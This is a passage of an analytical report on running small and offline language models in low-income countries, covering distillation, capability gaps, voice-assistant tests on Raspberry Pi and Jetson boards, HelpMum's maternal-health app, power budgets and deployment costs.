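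Students can also lose some of the teacher's uncertainty. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), the teacher was highly uncertain about 18.5 percent of tokens and the student about only 6.8 percent. This suggests that the student considers fewer lines of reasoning, but it doesn't prove that the student gives more confident wrong answers, because the figures measure uncertainty about word choice.

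In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 70 percent on MMLU-Pro, which covers a broad range of subjects. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, then trained a Qwen model of the same size on answers from its much larger R1 model, and the new model scored 62 and 74 percent. The larger gain came on the test that depends more on reasoning, as expected from the experiments. But the new model also writes out long reasoning before it answers, which takes time and battery power.

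### How far small models trail the best ones

Epoch AI's latest estimate for consumer hardware, from August 2025, is of how many months the best open-weight models that fit on a single top gaming GPU took to match the scores of the best closed models. Epoch AI's 2026 updates cover open-weight models of any size, including ones as large as Kimi K3. The table also includes a December 2026 comparison by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, described below.

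| Open-weight models | Test | Date | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit on one gaming GPU | GPQA Diamond | August 2025 | 7.4 months |
| Fit on one gaming GPU | MMLU-Pro | August 2025 | 7.3 months |
| Fit on one gaming GPU | Artificial Analysis index, a mix of tests | August 2025 | 6.3 months |
| Fit on one gaming GPU | LM Arena, users' votes between answers | August 2025 | 12.4 months |
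| Any size | Epoch Capabilities Index, a mix of tests | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Any size | Cybersecurity tests | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Any size | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | December 2026 | 3 months for the best Chinese model, 6 for the best American one |

The first three rows are not independent, since the Artificial Analysis index includes both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Epoch AI also warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. The users' votes, which are harder to tune for, also suggest a longer lag.

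Epoch AI compares the four-month gap of May 2026 to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its *Open-weight models* page lists the cybersecurity result and a similar lag of about seven months on a furniture assembly test. The December row comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, in which Raschka (2026) looked up when a closed model on public sale had first matched each open one. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have had equally strong private models before these closed models went on sale.

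None of the 2026 figures is for a model that a household could run. The gap for large models has stayed at a few months. The gap for small ones may have narrowed since August 2025, but nobody seems to have repeated Epoch AI's consumer estimate. "Consumer hardware" also means something different in a poor country. An RTX 5090 cost up to $2,500, more than two years' average income in a low-income country, and that doesn't include the rest of the computer.

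There is less evidence for phones. The venture investor Tunguz calculates that a model with 4 billion parameters matched GPT-4o on HumanEval, a test of short programming exercises, 23 months after GPT-4o came out. That is a single, fairly easy test, but small models have certainly improved quickly. According to the World Bank's World Development Report 2026, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, those models would take up 270 GB and 1.9 GB.

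### What small models do well and badly

In *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues tested more than 20 models on about a million single questions, half of them real ChatGPT prompts. They counted a model as local if it had no more than 20 billion active parameters. For 88.7 percent of the questions, at least one local model gave a good answer.

That figure is close to an upper limit, because it assumes that someone always knows which model to ask. Adding models also raises it by chance. If a dozen models guessed independently on a question with ten options, at least one would be right 72 percent of the time. Such luck may help explain why the pool of local models beat a smaller pool of leading cloud models on three of the four sets of questions.

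A user who runs only one model can expect a lower success rate. Averaged over the four sets, success rates were 49.6 percent for Qwen3-4B, which fits on a phone, 60 percent for Qwen3-14B and 71.4 percent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. gpt-oss-120B counts as local because few of its parameters are active at once, but it takes about 60 GB of memory at 4 bits, so it needs an expensive workstation.

The pool did best on ordinary chat (97.8 percent) and worst on expert questions from 285 graduate subjects (77 percent). The chat score is generous because a language model judged the answers and a local model only had to match Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model. The main tests also used single questions. Small models are likely to have more trouble with long tasks, in which one early mistake spoils the later steps.

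Small models also have less room to store facts. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, which would take about 2 GB at 4 bits, scored 61 percent on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's data, against 49 for GPT-4o. On MMLU-Pro it scored 52 percent, against 74 for GPT-4o. Unlike GPT-4o, Hunyuan reasons before answering. Reasoning helps on hard science questions but cannot supply a missing fact. An application can supply missing facts by looking them up in a stored document and adding them to the question.

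Models of every size do poorly in languages with little digital text. Even the largest do far worse in African languages than in English or French, according to the World Bank. A general small model probably does worse still, because it has less capacity for languages that were rare in its training data. But a small model can do well at a narrow task. The World Bank cites one, adapted for the purpose, that beat a much larger model at detecting hate speech on Nigerian Twitter. UlizaLlama, a Swahili model adapted from Meta's open-weight Llama, answers health questions for the Kenyan service PROMPTS, which has enrolled more than 3 million users. In a trial across 40 Kenyan health facilities, women who used PROMPTS knew more and sought care more often than those who didn't. The trial tested the whole messaging service, so it didn't measure the quality of the model's Swahili answers.

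Narrow models that choose a label are smaller and easier to test than models that write text. Nuru, an app that diagnoses crop disease from a photo of a leaf, was more accurate than agricultural advisers. Cough Against TB, an Indian screening app, flagged nine in ten people who had tuberculosis, though its usefulness also depends on how many healthy people it flags. Such models can fail in unfamiliar conditions. A tool for detecting diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the photos nurses took, because the clinics' lighting differed from that in its training images. The tool sent its images over the internet for analysis, so a shortage of memory in the clinics did not cause the problem.

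### "Small AI" as a category

The World Bank calls all these applications *small AI*. Its *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) used the term for affordable, easy-to-use applications on everyday devices such as phones, and its April brief *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) similarly described practical tools that run on such devices. The World Development Report states that the model itself can stay large and remote, as long as people can reach it by text message or voice call from a basic phone.

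The report matches the size of a model to the machine that can run it. The third column below uses the memory rule at 4 bits.

| Parameters | Memory, World Bank | Memory at 4 bits | Where it can run | Connection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 billion | 2–20 GB | Up to 5 GB | Phone or laptop | None |
| 10–100 billion | 20–200 GB | 5–50 GB | Single server | Local network |
| More than 100 billion | More than 200 GB | More than 50 GB | Data centre | Constant internet |

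The World Bank's figures come to about 16 bits per parameter at the top of each range, so quantization to 4 bits lets a machine hold a model up to four times as large. The World Bank presents the figures as rough orders of magnitude, and some models and devices don't fit them. gpt-oss-120B belongs in the bottom row but runs on a workstation, while a cheap phone lacks the 5 GB of free memory that a 10-billion-parameter model needs. Device tests by the mobile industry body GSMA and the Nigerian company Awarri better show what ordinary phones can do.

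Small AI includes much more than small models. Of the report's five example applications, only Nuru and Cough Against TB run offline on a phone. PROMPTS runs a small model on its own server. Rori, the maths tutor on WhatsApp, and Ask Viamo Anything, which answers spoken questions over a phone call, both use large models in the cloud. They reach people with poor devices, but they fail if the provider withdraws the model or the network goes down. The report also lists lower energy use per task as a feature of small AI, which is true of Nuru but hardly of a phone call to a large model. The number of people who use small AI is therefore a poor measure of how many use a model that runs nearby.

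### Where small models come from

Epoch AI's consumer-hardware data list 44 small open-weight models and variants, of which 18 come from Chinese developers, 16 from American ones, six from France's Mistral, three from South Korea's LG and one from the United Arab Emirates. The Chinese models include 12 from Alibaba's Qwen family and three that DeepSeek built on Qwen models. The list is weighted towards highly ranked models, so it omits many national projects but covers the models most developers would want to start from.

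Many local models begin with one of these. Latam-GPT, a Latin American project, adapted an open model from Meta, just as UlizaLlama did. India's Sarvam trained its model from scratch with chips from the government's national AI programme. Training a small general model still takes more computing power and expertise than adapting one, and the developer has to test it broadly for safety. (Small models generally fall below the amounts of training compute that trigger some AI laws.)

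Users who have already downloaded a model depend on its developers only for newer models. That still matters, because the model they have becomes more outdated the longer they go without replacing it. The World Bank reports that the share of notable new models with open weights has declined steadily since 2020.

A dispute over distillation could reduce the supply further. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of training on its models' outputs. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale".

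How much the supply would suffer depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American models as teachers. They have a strong reason to take shortcuts. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu combined. But the researcher Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, doubts that the strongest American models help Chinese developers much. He argues that using a model like Fable as a teacher throughout training would cost too much, and that automated grading of answers is too messy to help greatly. On-policy distillation also needs the teacher's probabilities, which supports his view, although training on text alone can work well too, as DeepSeek's Qwen model showed.

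If American companies succeeded in blocking Chinese developers' access to their models, progress would probably slow first in China's largest models. Progress in small models would then slow too, because companies such as DeepSeek use their own large models to train small ones. Users in poor countries would be hurt more if sanctions discouraged customers from using Chinese models, or if Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, than by this loss of access. Small American models such as Google's Gemma, Microsoft's Phi and OpenAI's gpt-oss would still be available, but with fewer rivals their developers would have less reason to release new ones.

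Stricter enforcement could also affect people outside the dispute. A Kenyan developer who uses a closed American model to write Swahili training examples for a small model is also distilling, and might break the same terms if the provider regards the small model as a competitor.

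## Running AI offline

A small model on the user's device keeps working when the nearest mobile mast shuts down, and no provider can withdraw it. But a model that only reads and writes text is little use to someone who cannot read, or whose language is rarely written. Several offline projects in Africa are therefore built around speech, so they have to run more than one model on the same battery.

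### The parts of a voice assistant

In October 2025 GSMA announced a programme to build AI models for African languages, with partners including mobile operators and Awarri (GSMA, 2025). *Offline AI Modules* (Afariogun, Jenrola and Nezami, 2026) describes a voice assistant that GSMA and Awarri designed so that local developers could build it from off-the-shelf parts.

A microphone records the question, and software trims the silence, evens out the volume and reduces the noise. A speech recognition model turns the recording into text. A language model reads the text and writes a reply, which a speech synthesis model reads aloud. A control program runs these steps in order and handles failures and timeouts. Only one model works at a time, which keeps the memory needed predictable, but the user has to wait for each step:

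wait = speech recognition + reading the question + writing the first sentence + speech synthesis

The design has a cheap version and a more powerful one. The cheap version uses a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer board about the size of a bank card, with 16 GB of memory and no GPU that the language model can use. An add-on board supplies the microphone, speaker, buttons and a small screen, and a battery pack keeps the device running during power cuts. The powerful version uses Nvidia's Jetson Orin NX, a small board with its own GPU.

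### The GSMA and Awarri tests

Afariogun and colleagues disconnected the boards from the network and tested three open-weight models. They ran each model on the Jetson at four levels of precision, from 16 bits per parameter down to about 4, and on the Pi only at 4 bits. To check whether the models understood African languages, the researchers had the models label 400 news articles, 80 each in English, Hausa, Igbo, Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba. The labels were entertainment, health, politics and sports, so guessing would score 25 percent.

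| Model at 4 bits | Tokens per second, Jetson | Tokens per second, Pi | First response, Pi | Topic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8 | 7.5 | 2.0 s | 89.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 23.4 | 6.8 | 1.6 s | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 21.9 | 6.1 | 2.2 s | 82.5% |

Gemma 4 E2B was the fastest and most accurate of the three. Quantization did not measurably lower its accuracy. The 16-bit version scored 88.8 percent but wrote only 11 tokens a second.

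All three models generate text on the Pi faster than people read English. The Pi generates text at about a quarter of the Jetson's speed but processes prompts at less than a twentieth, because generating text depends mainly on memory bandwidth and processing prompts on computing power. The first-response times match the time the Pi needs to process a prompt of just 64 tokens. Adding a 300-token passage from a health guideline would delay Gemma 4 E2B's response by about nine more seconds.

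The accuracy scores show that the models can identify a text's topic, which is much easier than giving sound advice in the same language. Each language had only 80 articles, so a score of 85 percent could be off by about eight points. Gemma 2 scored higher in Igbo (88.8 percent) than in English (82.5 percent), probably more because of the articles than because of its command of either language.

For speech recognition, Afariogun and colleagues tested two versions of a model called Ethio-ASR on recordings in Amharic and Oromo, both spoken in Ethiopia. The usual measure is the word error rate:

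word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken

On the Pi, the small version, with 94 million parameters, had an error rate of 29 percent in Amharic and took about three seconds per recording. A version with 600 million parameters cut the error rate to 25 percent but took 15 seconds, too slow for conversation. In Oromo, error rates ranged from 70 to 76 percent across both versions and both boards. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of Oromo training data, which a faster chip would not fix. The Oromo error rate was only about 26 percent when measured by letters, so many of the wrong words were probably off by only a few letters.

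At a word error rate of 29 percent, a ten-word question would reach the language model with about three errors. If errors were random, only about 3 percent of such questions would arrive without any. A language model can often infer the meaning from the other words, but it cannot reliably recover the name of a medicine or a missing "not".

Afariogun and colleagues conclude that the whole voice system is feasible on affordable hardware, but their results so far support this only for its separate parts. They tested the language models on Nigerian languages and English and the speech recognition on Ethiopian languages, so they did not test the full system in any language. They also report no times for speech synthesis or for a complete spoken exchange. On the Pi, the system would take about seven seconds to recognise a question, read it and write a 15-token first sentence, before speech synthesis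 begins.

### A power budget for one device

While Gemma 4 E2B was running on the Jetson, the board's power peaked at 21.2 watts. Dividing power by speed gives the energy per token:

21.2 W ÷ 28.8 tokens per second = 0.74 joules per token

A 300-token answer therefore takes about 220 joules, or 0.06 Wh. That is less than a fifth of the 0.34 Wh that Bahi estimates for a short chat answer in a data centre, though the data centre would run a much larger model.

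The real figure is probably somewhat higher. In *Seeing at the Edge*, Liao, Kondle and colleagues (2026) tested the Jetson Orin Nano, a smaller board in the same family, with a separate power meter and found that its built-in sensor showed only about 76 percent of the power going in. If the same holds for the Orin NX, the true peak was about 28 watts and an answer took 0.08 Wh. Average power is lower than peak power, which offsets some of the sensor's undercount.

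A slower board can use more energy for the same output. The Pi 5 peaks at about 10 watts when it runs language models, according to *An Evaluation of LLMs Inference on Popular Single-board Computers* (2025). At 7.5 tokens a second, it would take 40 seconds and use about 0.11 Wh to write the same 300 tokens, more than the Jetson would.

The device uses more electricity waiting between questions than answering them. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) points out that a device with a model loaded uses power even when it is writing nothing, and recommends measuring this idle power on the first runs. Liao and colleagues measured idle power of 4.0 watts for a Pi 5 with an accelerator board attached and 5.7 watts for the Jetson Orin Nano. The table assumes 200 answers a day and uses the Nano's idle power for the Orin NX. The row for answers counts only the power above idle.

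| | Raspberry Pi 5 | Jetson |
|---|---|---|
| Power while answering | 10 W | 28 W |
| Time per answer, including speech recognition | 45 s | 11 s |
| Extra energy for 200 answers | 15 Wh | 14 Wh |
| Idle energy over 24 hours | 96 Wh | 137 Wh |
| Daily total, always on | about 110 Wh | about 150 Wh |
| Daily total, on for 8 hours | about 47 Wh | about 59 Wh |

When the device stays on, it uses roughly nine-tenths of its energy while idle, so switching it off outside clinic hours saves far more than a more efficient model would.

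Two more formulas give the size of the battery and the solar panel:

battery capacity = daily energy × days without sun ÷ usable share of the battery

panel power = daily energy ÷ (hours of full sun × share of energy not lost)

A Pi that stays on needs a battery of about 280 Wh and a panel of about 32 watts, assuming two days of reserve, 80 percent usable battery capacity, five hours of full sun a day and 30 percent losses. Under the same conditions, a Jetson needs about 380 Wh and 43 watts. These panels only just cover daily use, so a careful designer would double them to let the battery recover after cloudy days. A Pi used eight hours a day could run on a 120 Wh battery and a 13-watt panel, or 26 watts with the same doubling.

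Actual off-grid equipment has much larger power margins. *Project SPARROW and the Future of Conservation Technology* (2026) describes a solar-powered monitoring device that uses about 300 Wh a day and has 200 watts of panels and a 2.4 kWh battery, enough for eight days without sun. That much storage makes sense for a device in a forest that nobody visits, but a clinic with a working grid needs much less. An always-on Pi would need roughly 23 Wh to get through Kenya's five-hour evening cuts, about as much as two phone batteries hold.

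Heat can also slow the device down. In Liao and colleagues' image tests, a Pi 5 running without a break overheated after 14 to 17 minutes and then generated text about a quarter more slowly, even though the room was only about 20 °C. With an accelerator board, it stayed cool and used 63 percent less energy per token on text questions. Afariogun and colleagues saw no slowdown, but they let the device rest for five minutes before each run. Serving a queue of patients in a hot clinic would be a harder test than either study's.

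*Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) cites an estimate that a compressed model drains 2 to 5 percent of a phone's battery per minute of continuous use. At that rate, a phone with a 12 Wh battery would have to draw 14 to 36 watts, far more than it can give off as heat for long. The iPhone figure in *AgentStop*, 0.1 percent of the battery per 100 tokens, is more plausible. Fifty 300-token answers would then use about 15 percent of a charge.

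### HelpMum and MAM-AI

Nigeria had about 75,000 maternal deaths in 2023, more than a quarter of the world total. The health organisation HelpMum has built an Android assistant for pregnant women, new mothers and community health workers there. It answers questions without an internet connection, using a language model on the phone and 21,673 question-and-answer passages that clinicians have checked. The model can search these passages by keyword to look up facts.

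*Offline-First Quantized AI* (Okenla, John and colleagues, 2026) compared models for a chatbot by running 45 simulated conversations, with 312 turns for each model, on an emulator, which is software that imitates a phone. Gemma 4 E2B scored 3.89 out of 4 for remembering what the user had said earlier, and the much smaller Qwen3.5 0.8B scored 2.18. Qwen was about twice as fast and used 1.7 GB of memory, compared with Gemma's 4.2 GB. The team chose Gemma because a chatbot that forgets how far along a pregnancy is could give the wrong advice.

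Clinicians then rated Gemma's answers to 150 single questions and accepted 147 of them. The average score was 3.8 out of 4, but the reviewers did not agree closely, with one giving an average of 2.63 where the other two gave 3.97. The strictest reviewer's overall average was still about 3.5, so the answers were probably decent, but the 98 percent acceptance rate is partly due to lenient marking. HelpMum's own doctors also wrote the questions and the marking criteria.

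Searching the checked passages improved few answers. The search found an acceptable passage for only 74 of the 150 questions. Of the answers to those 74, 11 improved, 52 stayed about the same, four got worse, and seven had weaknesses that the researchers could not trace to the passage. When a user asked which records a mother should keep, the search returned a passage about nutrition, and the model answered about diet.

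On a Samsung phone with 6 GB of memory, the median answer took 14.3 seconds, including 8.6 seconds before the first word. The test covered only nine requests, none of which used the search. The phone generated about 22 tokens a second, three times as fast as the Pi, which ran a different version of the same model. But the phone took much longer to start answering, probably because it had to process its instructions and the conversation history as well as the question.

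Cheaper phones may be unable to run an offline assistant. On an emulator with 4 GB of memory, the operating system shut Gemma down while it was loading. Qwen loaded, but after ten minutes it had not finished its first full answer with retrieved passages. *Multilinguality at the Edge* (2026) puts typical phone memory at 6 to 12 GB, but many people who most need an offline assistant own a phone with less.

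A related project, MAM-AI, searches medical guidelines on a device to answer questions from nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Okenla and colleagues cite it as a precedent but list its technical report as withdrawn, so its results are weak evidence.

Neither project has published results from health workers using the assistant in daily practice. HelpMum's tests used prepared questions and simulated conversations, with no patients, so they do not show whether a midwife would trust the answers, notice a wrong one or refer more women to hospital in time.

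### Evidence from the field

No published study appears to have measured how using an offline language model affects people's health, income or learning, and none of these projects reports a large number of users. *Multilinguality at the Edge* lists successful deployments in health care, farming and law, but it defines "the edge" by limited hardware, so a system on the list may still need a network.

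Other projects are at an early stage or have published few results. GSMA's *ToumAI* describes a January 2026 grant for a voice interface in Maghrebi Arabic and Berber languages that would run offline on budget phones in rural Morocco. ICTworks' *Offline, Local and Cited* (2026), written by a parent who had struggled to find reliable information when a son had bronchitis, describes a child-health assistant for African parents.

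The best evidence for offline AI is still for narrow tools such as the crop-disease app Nuru. Whitehead (2026), in *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers*, reports that a fever-tracking system that health workers tried in four Ugandan districts largely agreed with the judgment of village health workers. That is a useful first test, but a system can agree with health workers and still repeat their mistakes, and the pilot is not specifically evidence for offline AI.

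### Speech models that recognise only set words

Many tasks do not need a model that can write. A farm survey asks which crop someone planted, in which season, and whether they used fertiliser, and each question has a short list of possible answers. *Towards Model as a Library* (Fendji, 2026) proposes small speech models that recognise only the words on such a list.

The method starts with a small network that turns any recording into a list of numbers, so that recordings of the same word produce similar lists. To add a word, a field worker records local speakers saying it, typically five to ten times, and the device averages the results into a reference list. When a farmer answers a question, the device scores how similar the answer is to each reference. If the best score is above a threshold, the device accepts that word. Otherwise, it rejects the answer.

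If the threshold is 0.80 and an answer scores 0.91 against "maize" and 0.74 against "millet", the device records "maize". If the scores were 0.77 and 0.74, it would record nothing and could ask again. With a higher threshold, the device records fewer wrong words but rejects more correct ones.

The system can return only words that someone has recorded, so it cannot invent an answer, but it can still record the wrong crop or symptom. Fendji acknowledges that these errors could do real harm in health and farming surveys and has not yet analysed them.

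Fendji estimates that the network and four word lists would together take up 46 to 202 kilobytes, and that the model would respond within 60 milliseconds on an Android phone. Even at 202 kilobytes, it would be about 15,000 times smaller than Gemma 4 E2B at 4 bits. Organisations could also convert existing digital forms to voice, since a drop-down menu already lists the allowed answers. People who cannot read could then fill them in.

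Nobody has built the system yet. The size and speed estimates come from published tests of similar networks, and the system's accuracy in a noisy market or a village is unknown. Fendji also has no worked-out method for spoken numbers, which have too many possible values for a fixed list. For surveys, the approach still looks more promising than a language model, mainly because a rejected answer is easier to notice than a plausible wrong one. A farmer with an open question about an unfamiliar pest would need a different tool.

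### Synchronising when a connection returns

Many offline systems are hybrids that answer locally and exchange data whenever they find a network. HelpMum's app stores conversations and technical records on the phone and sends them once it reconnects. In Okenla and colleagues' tests, 46 of 47 transfers succeeded. The SPARROW device switches on its satellite link for about an hour a day. The link draws 20 to 25 watts, so leaving it on all day would use 480 to 600 Wh, more than the rest of the device uses.

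Devices also have to download updates, and the size of an update limits how often they can receive it. Gemma 4 E2B is about 3.1 GB at 4 bits. Downloading it at one megabit a second takes almost seven hours, and at $2 per gigabyte it costs about $6, several days' income for an average person in a low-income country. If each of HelpMum's passages is about a kilobyte, the whole collection is 22 megabytes, which would take three minutes to download and cost about 4 cents. Fendji expects updates to the word lists to be 50 kilobytes at most. A project can therefore update its facts every week but might replace its model only once a year.

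HelpMum keeps the passages separate from the conversation history so it can replace them without deleting a user's records. It also left some time-sensitive material out of the collection, so fewer passages can go out of date.

However, new passages correct only the answers that use them. HelpMum's search found a suitable passage for about half of the test questions. For the rest, the model relies on its training, and any outdated advice it learned then remains until someone installs a new model.

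Outdated answers build up with the time between connections:

outdated answers = answers per day × share affected × (days to prepare the update + half the days between connections)

Suppose the health ministry changes the dose of a common medicine, and 2 of the 200 questions a clinic asks its offline device each day are about that medicine. If the update is ready at once and the device connects every 30 days, it gives about 30 outdated answers on average. If doctors take 60 days to check and approve the new passage, it gives about 150. Connecting more often would then help little, because most of the delay comes before the update is ready.

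Unreported errors build up in the same way. In HelpMum's test, one of three reviewers flagged a critical error in one answer out of 150. One flag is far too little to estimate an error rate, but if one in 150 held in use, a device giving 200 answers a day would produce about 40 such errors in a month. A company that runs a hosted model can spot a recurring mistake and correct it for everyone at once. With an offline system, often only the user sees the mistake, and they may not recognize it because they asked without knowing the answer.

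Sending the records later helps only if someone reads them. Five hundred clinics that each gave 200 answers a day would send three million answers a month, so staff could check only a sample, probably starting with questions about emergencies. Uploading conversations about pregnancy also gives up some of the privacy that Afariogun and colleagues list as a benefit of working offline.

The records will also be incomplete. A phone that breaks or is stolen before it reconnects never uploads its conversations, and the clinics with the worst connections report last and wait longest for corrections. An error rate calculated from the uploaded records would mostly describe the clinics with better connections.

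## How the three options compare, and which ones people choose

A health service can send its staff's questions to a hosted model, run a small model on its own server, or give each clinic an offline device. Suppose a district has 20 clinics, and each asks 200 questions a day on 25 days a month, for a total of 100,000 questions a month. If each question takes 600 input tokens, including a passage from a health guideline, and 400 output tokens, the district needs 100 million tokens a month.

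### The monthly bill

*Cost-Optimal Foundation Model Deployment Portfolio for Transportation Management* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives January 2026 prices to help traffic control centres choose between models. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, cost $0.18 per million tokens from a hosting company. Claude Haiku 4.5, a mid-range closed model from Anthropic, cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, or an average of $2.60 per million for the district's mix of input and output.

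For the server, *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) prices an RTX 5090 at $2,000 and reports a speed of 180 tokens a second with Qwen3-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters. Suppose the rest of the computer and a backup battery cost $1,600, and the machine lasts three years. If it draws 600 watts while generating text and power costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds about $0.06 per million tokens.

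The price of an offline device is the least certain figure. Suppose a finished voice device, built around a Raspberry Pi as in the GSMA and Awarri design, costs $300 and also lasts three years. Suppose too that mobile data costs $2 per gigabyte and each exchange uses 50 kilobytes.

| Monthly cost for 20 clinics | Hosted Llama 3.1 8B | Hosted Claude Haiku 4.5 | One district server | 20 offline devices |
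|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | – | – | $100 | $167 |
| Model fees | $18 | $260 | – | – |
| Electricity | – | – | $6 | $4 |
| Mobile data | $10 | $10 | $10 | – |
| Total | $28 | $270 | $116 | $171 |

With the server, the district doesn't depend on foreign providers, but it still depends on the phone network, because 19 or 20 of the clinics are in other buildings and need mobile data to reach it.

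All these bills are small for a service that runs 20 clinics. A district might well pay $143 a month more for devices that keep working when the network fails, though each would run a much weaker model. At the speeds GSMA and Awarri measured, a Raspberry Pi would take about 75 seconds to answer each question and would spend just over four hours a day answering them.

If health workers already own phones with at least 6 GB of memory, the offline option costs almost nothing. That condition is hard to meet in the poorest countries, where a typical smartphone costs about 60 percent of a month's income, according to the World Bank.

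### The break-even point

A server costs nearly the same each month however little the clinics use it, while a hosted model charges by the token. The server becomes cheaper above this level of use:

monthly tokens = fixed monthly cost of local hardware ÷ (hosted price per token − local running cost per token)

Mobile data cancels out because both options need it. Against hosted Llama, the break-even volume is $100 ÷ ($0.18 − $0.06), or about 830 million tokens a month, more than eight times what the district uses. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, it is $100 ÷ ($2.60 − $0.06), or 39 million, which the district easily exceeds.

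The comparison with Llama is fairer, since a district that would accept a 30-billion-parameter model on its own server could also rent a similar one. A hosting company would probably charge more for the larger model, but even at double the price, break-even would be 333 million tokens.

One graphics card could not reach that level during clinic hours anyway. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis* puts the card's capacity at 114 million tokens in a month of 22 eight-hour days. If that figure counts only the tokens the model writes, the card could handle about 285 million tokens a month in the district's mix of tokens read and written.

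Cheng and colleagues' case study had a similar result. At 120 text queries an hour, a hosted Llama model cost $2 a month and a similar model on the centre's own card cost $45. Their figures imply that the card becomes cheaper at roughly 600 to 2,700 text queries an hour, depending on which hosted model it replaces. The district averages 139 an hour over the whole month. Images cost more to process, so their threshold was lower, at about 309 an hour. All these thresholds are too low, because the researchers counted only the card and its electricity as the costs of local hardware.

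Larger open models make the problem worse. gpt-oss-120B needs two data-centre GPUs that cost $30,000, according to *A Cost-Benefit Analysis*. Spread over three years of working hours, the cost is about $6 per million tokens, more than the output price of Claude Haiku 4.5. Using the GPUs around the clock would cut it to about $1.50, but clinics close at night and would not use them then.

### Low use, outages and repairs

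If staff ask only 20 questions per clinic per day, the hosted Llama bill falls to about $3 and the Haiku bill to $27, while the server still costs about $102. The server costs less than Haiku only above about 79 questions per clinic per day. New tools often get much less use than planned at first, so a district that buys hardware first takes on more risk than one that starts with a hosted model and buys a server once it knows the demand.

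Outages can raise both hardware and electricity costs. If the server has no backup, losing a quarter of clinic hours raises the hardware cost of each answer by a third. Using a diesel generator at 45 cents per kilowatt-hour raises the running cost to about $0.17 per million tokens, almost the price of hosted Llama, and raises the break-even point to 7.5 billion tokens. Kenya's evening load-shedding would hardly affect a clinic that closes at 5 pm, but it would affect a hospital ward. To keep running through a two-hour outage, the server would need up to 1.2 kilowatt-hours of battery storage, and a Raspberry Pi would need about 20 watt-hours.

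Repairs are easy to leave out of a budget. If the server lasts 18 months instead of 36, every break-even figure doubles. Paying a technician $25 a day to work on the server two days a month raises the break-even against Llama to 1.25 billion tokens. A server failure cuts off all 20 clinics, but a device failure cuts off only one. Two spare devices would add $17 a month, while a spare server would add $100.

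Language, by contrast, can make the server more competitive. In a language that takes 1.9 times as many tokens as English, the hosted bill nearly doubles, while the server's cost barely changes until the server runs out of capacity. The district would then break even against Llama at about 440,000 questions a month instead of 830,000, which is still more than four times the district's use.

### Capability, delay, blackouts and data

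| | Hosted model | District server | Offline device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Up to the strongest models on sale | Open models of up to about 40 billion parameters on one gaming card | Models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, weak on facts |
| Delay | Starts in a second or two on a good network | Similar, but longer when many clinics ask at once | About 24 seconds before a Raspberry Pi could start to speak |
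| Blackout at the clinic | Works while the phone and the nearest mast have power | Same, if the server has power | Works on its own battery |
| Blackout at the district office | No effect | All clinics lose service unless the server has backup | No effect |
| Network failure | Stops | Stops for clinics in other buildings | Keeps answering |
| Control of data | Questions leave the health service and often the country | Questions stay with the health service, which has to secure the server | Questions stay on the device until it synchronises, and a thief could take both |

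The Raspberry Pi's delay is long because it takes about 19 seconds to read the 600 tokens of input. A shorter guideline passage would reduce the delay but make the answers somewhat less accurate.

The server suits a single large hospital better than a scattered district. Hospital staff can reach it over the building's own network, so it keeps working when the outside connection fails, and one backup battery covers everyone. It also suits services that must by law keep patients' questions in the country, even if another option is cheaper by the break-even formula.

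### What firms and individuals use

Hosted chatbots are the most visible choice. In 2026 the World Bank surveyed formal firms with at least five workers in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand. On average, 20 percent had recently used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, compared with 34 percent in the United States. The gap was much narrower among small firms, with 5 to 19 workers (17 and 24 percent), than among larger firms (27 and 51 percent).

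Even some firms with few computers use AI. In Nigeria, 21 percent of firms that keep mainly handwritten records use it in some form, mostly chatbots on a phone.

These firms are better off than most. None of the six countries is a low-income one, and the survey left out informal businesses and those with fewer than five workers. Nearly 90 percent of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries work in businesses with fewer than ten people. The World Bank's *How AI travels* describes a survey of more than 2,200 investor-backed companies, which found that roughly 40 percent of those in emerging markets had adopted some AI. But companies that attract investors are even less representative than the firms in the first survey.

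Web traffic covers individuals as well as firms. More than 40 percent of ChatGPT's traffic came from middle-income countries in mid-2025, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam, according to the World Bank. Low-income countries accounted for only 0.2 percent of visits to the 60 most popular AI tools in April 2025, according to *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025).

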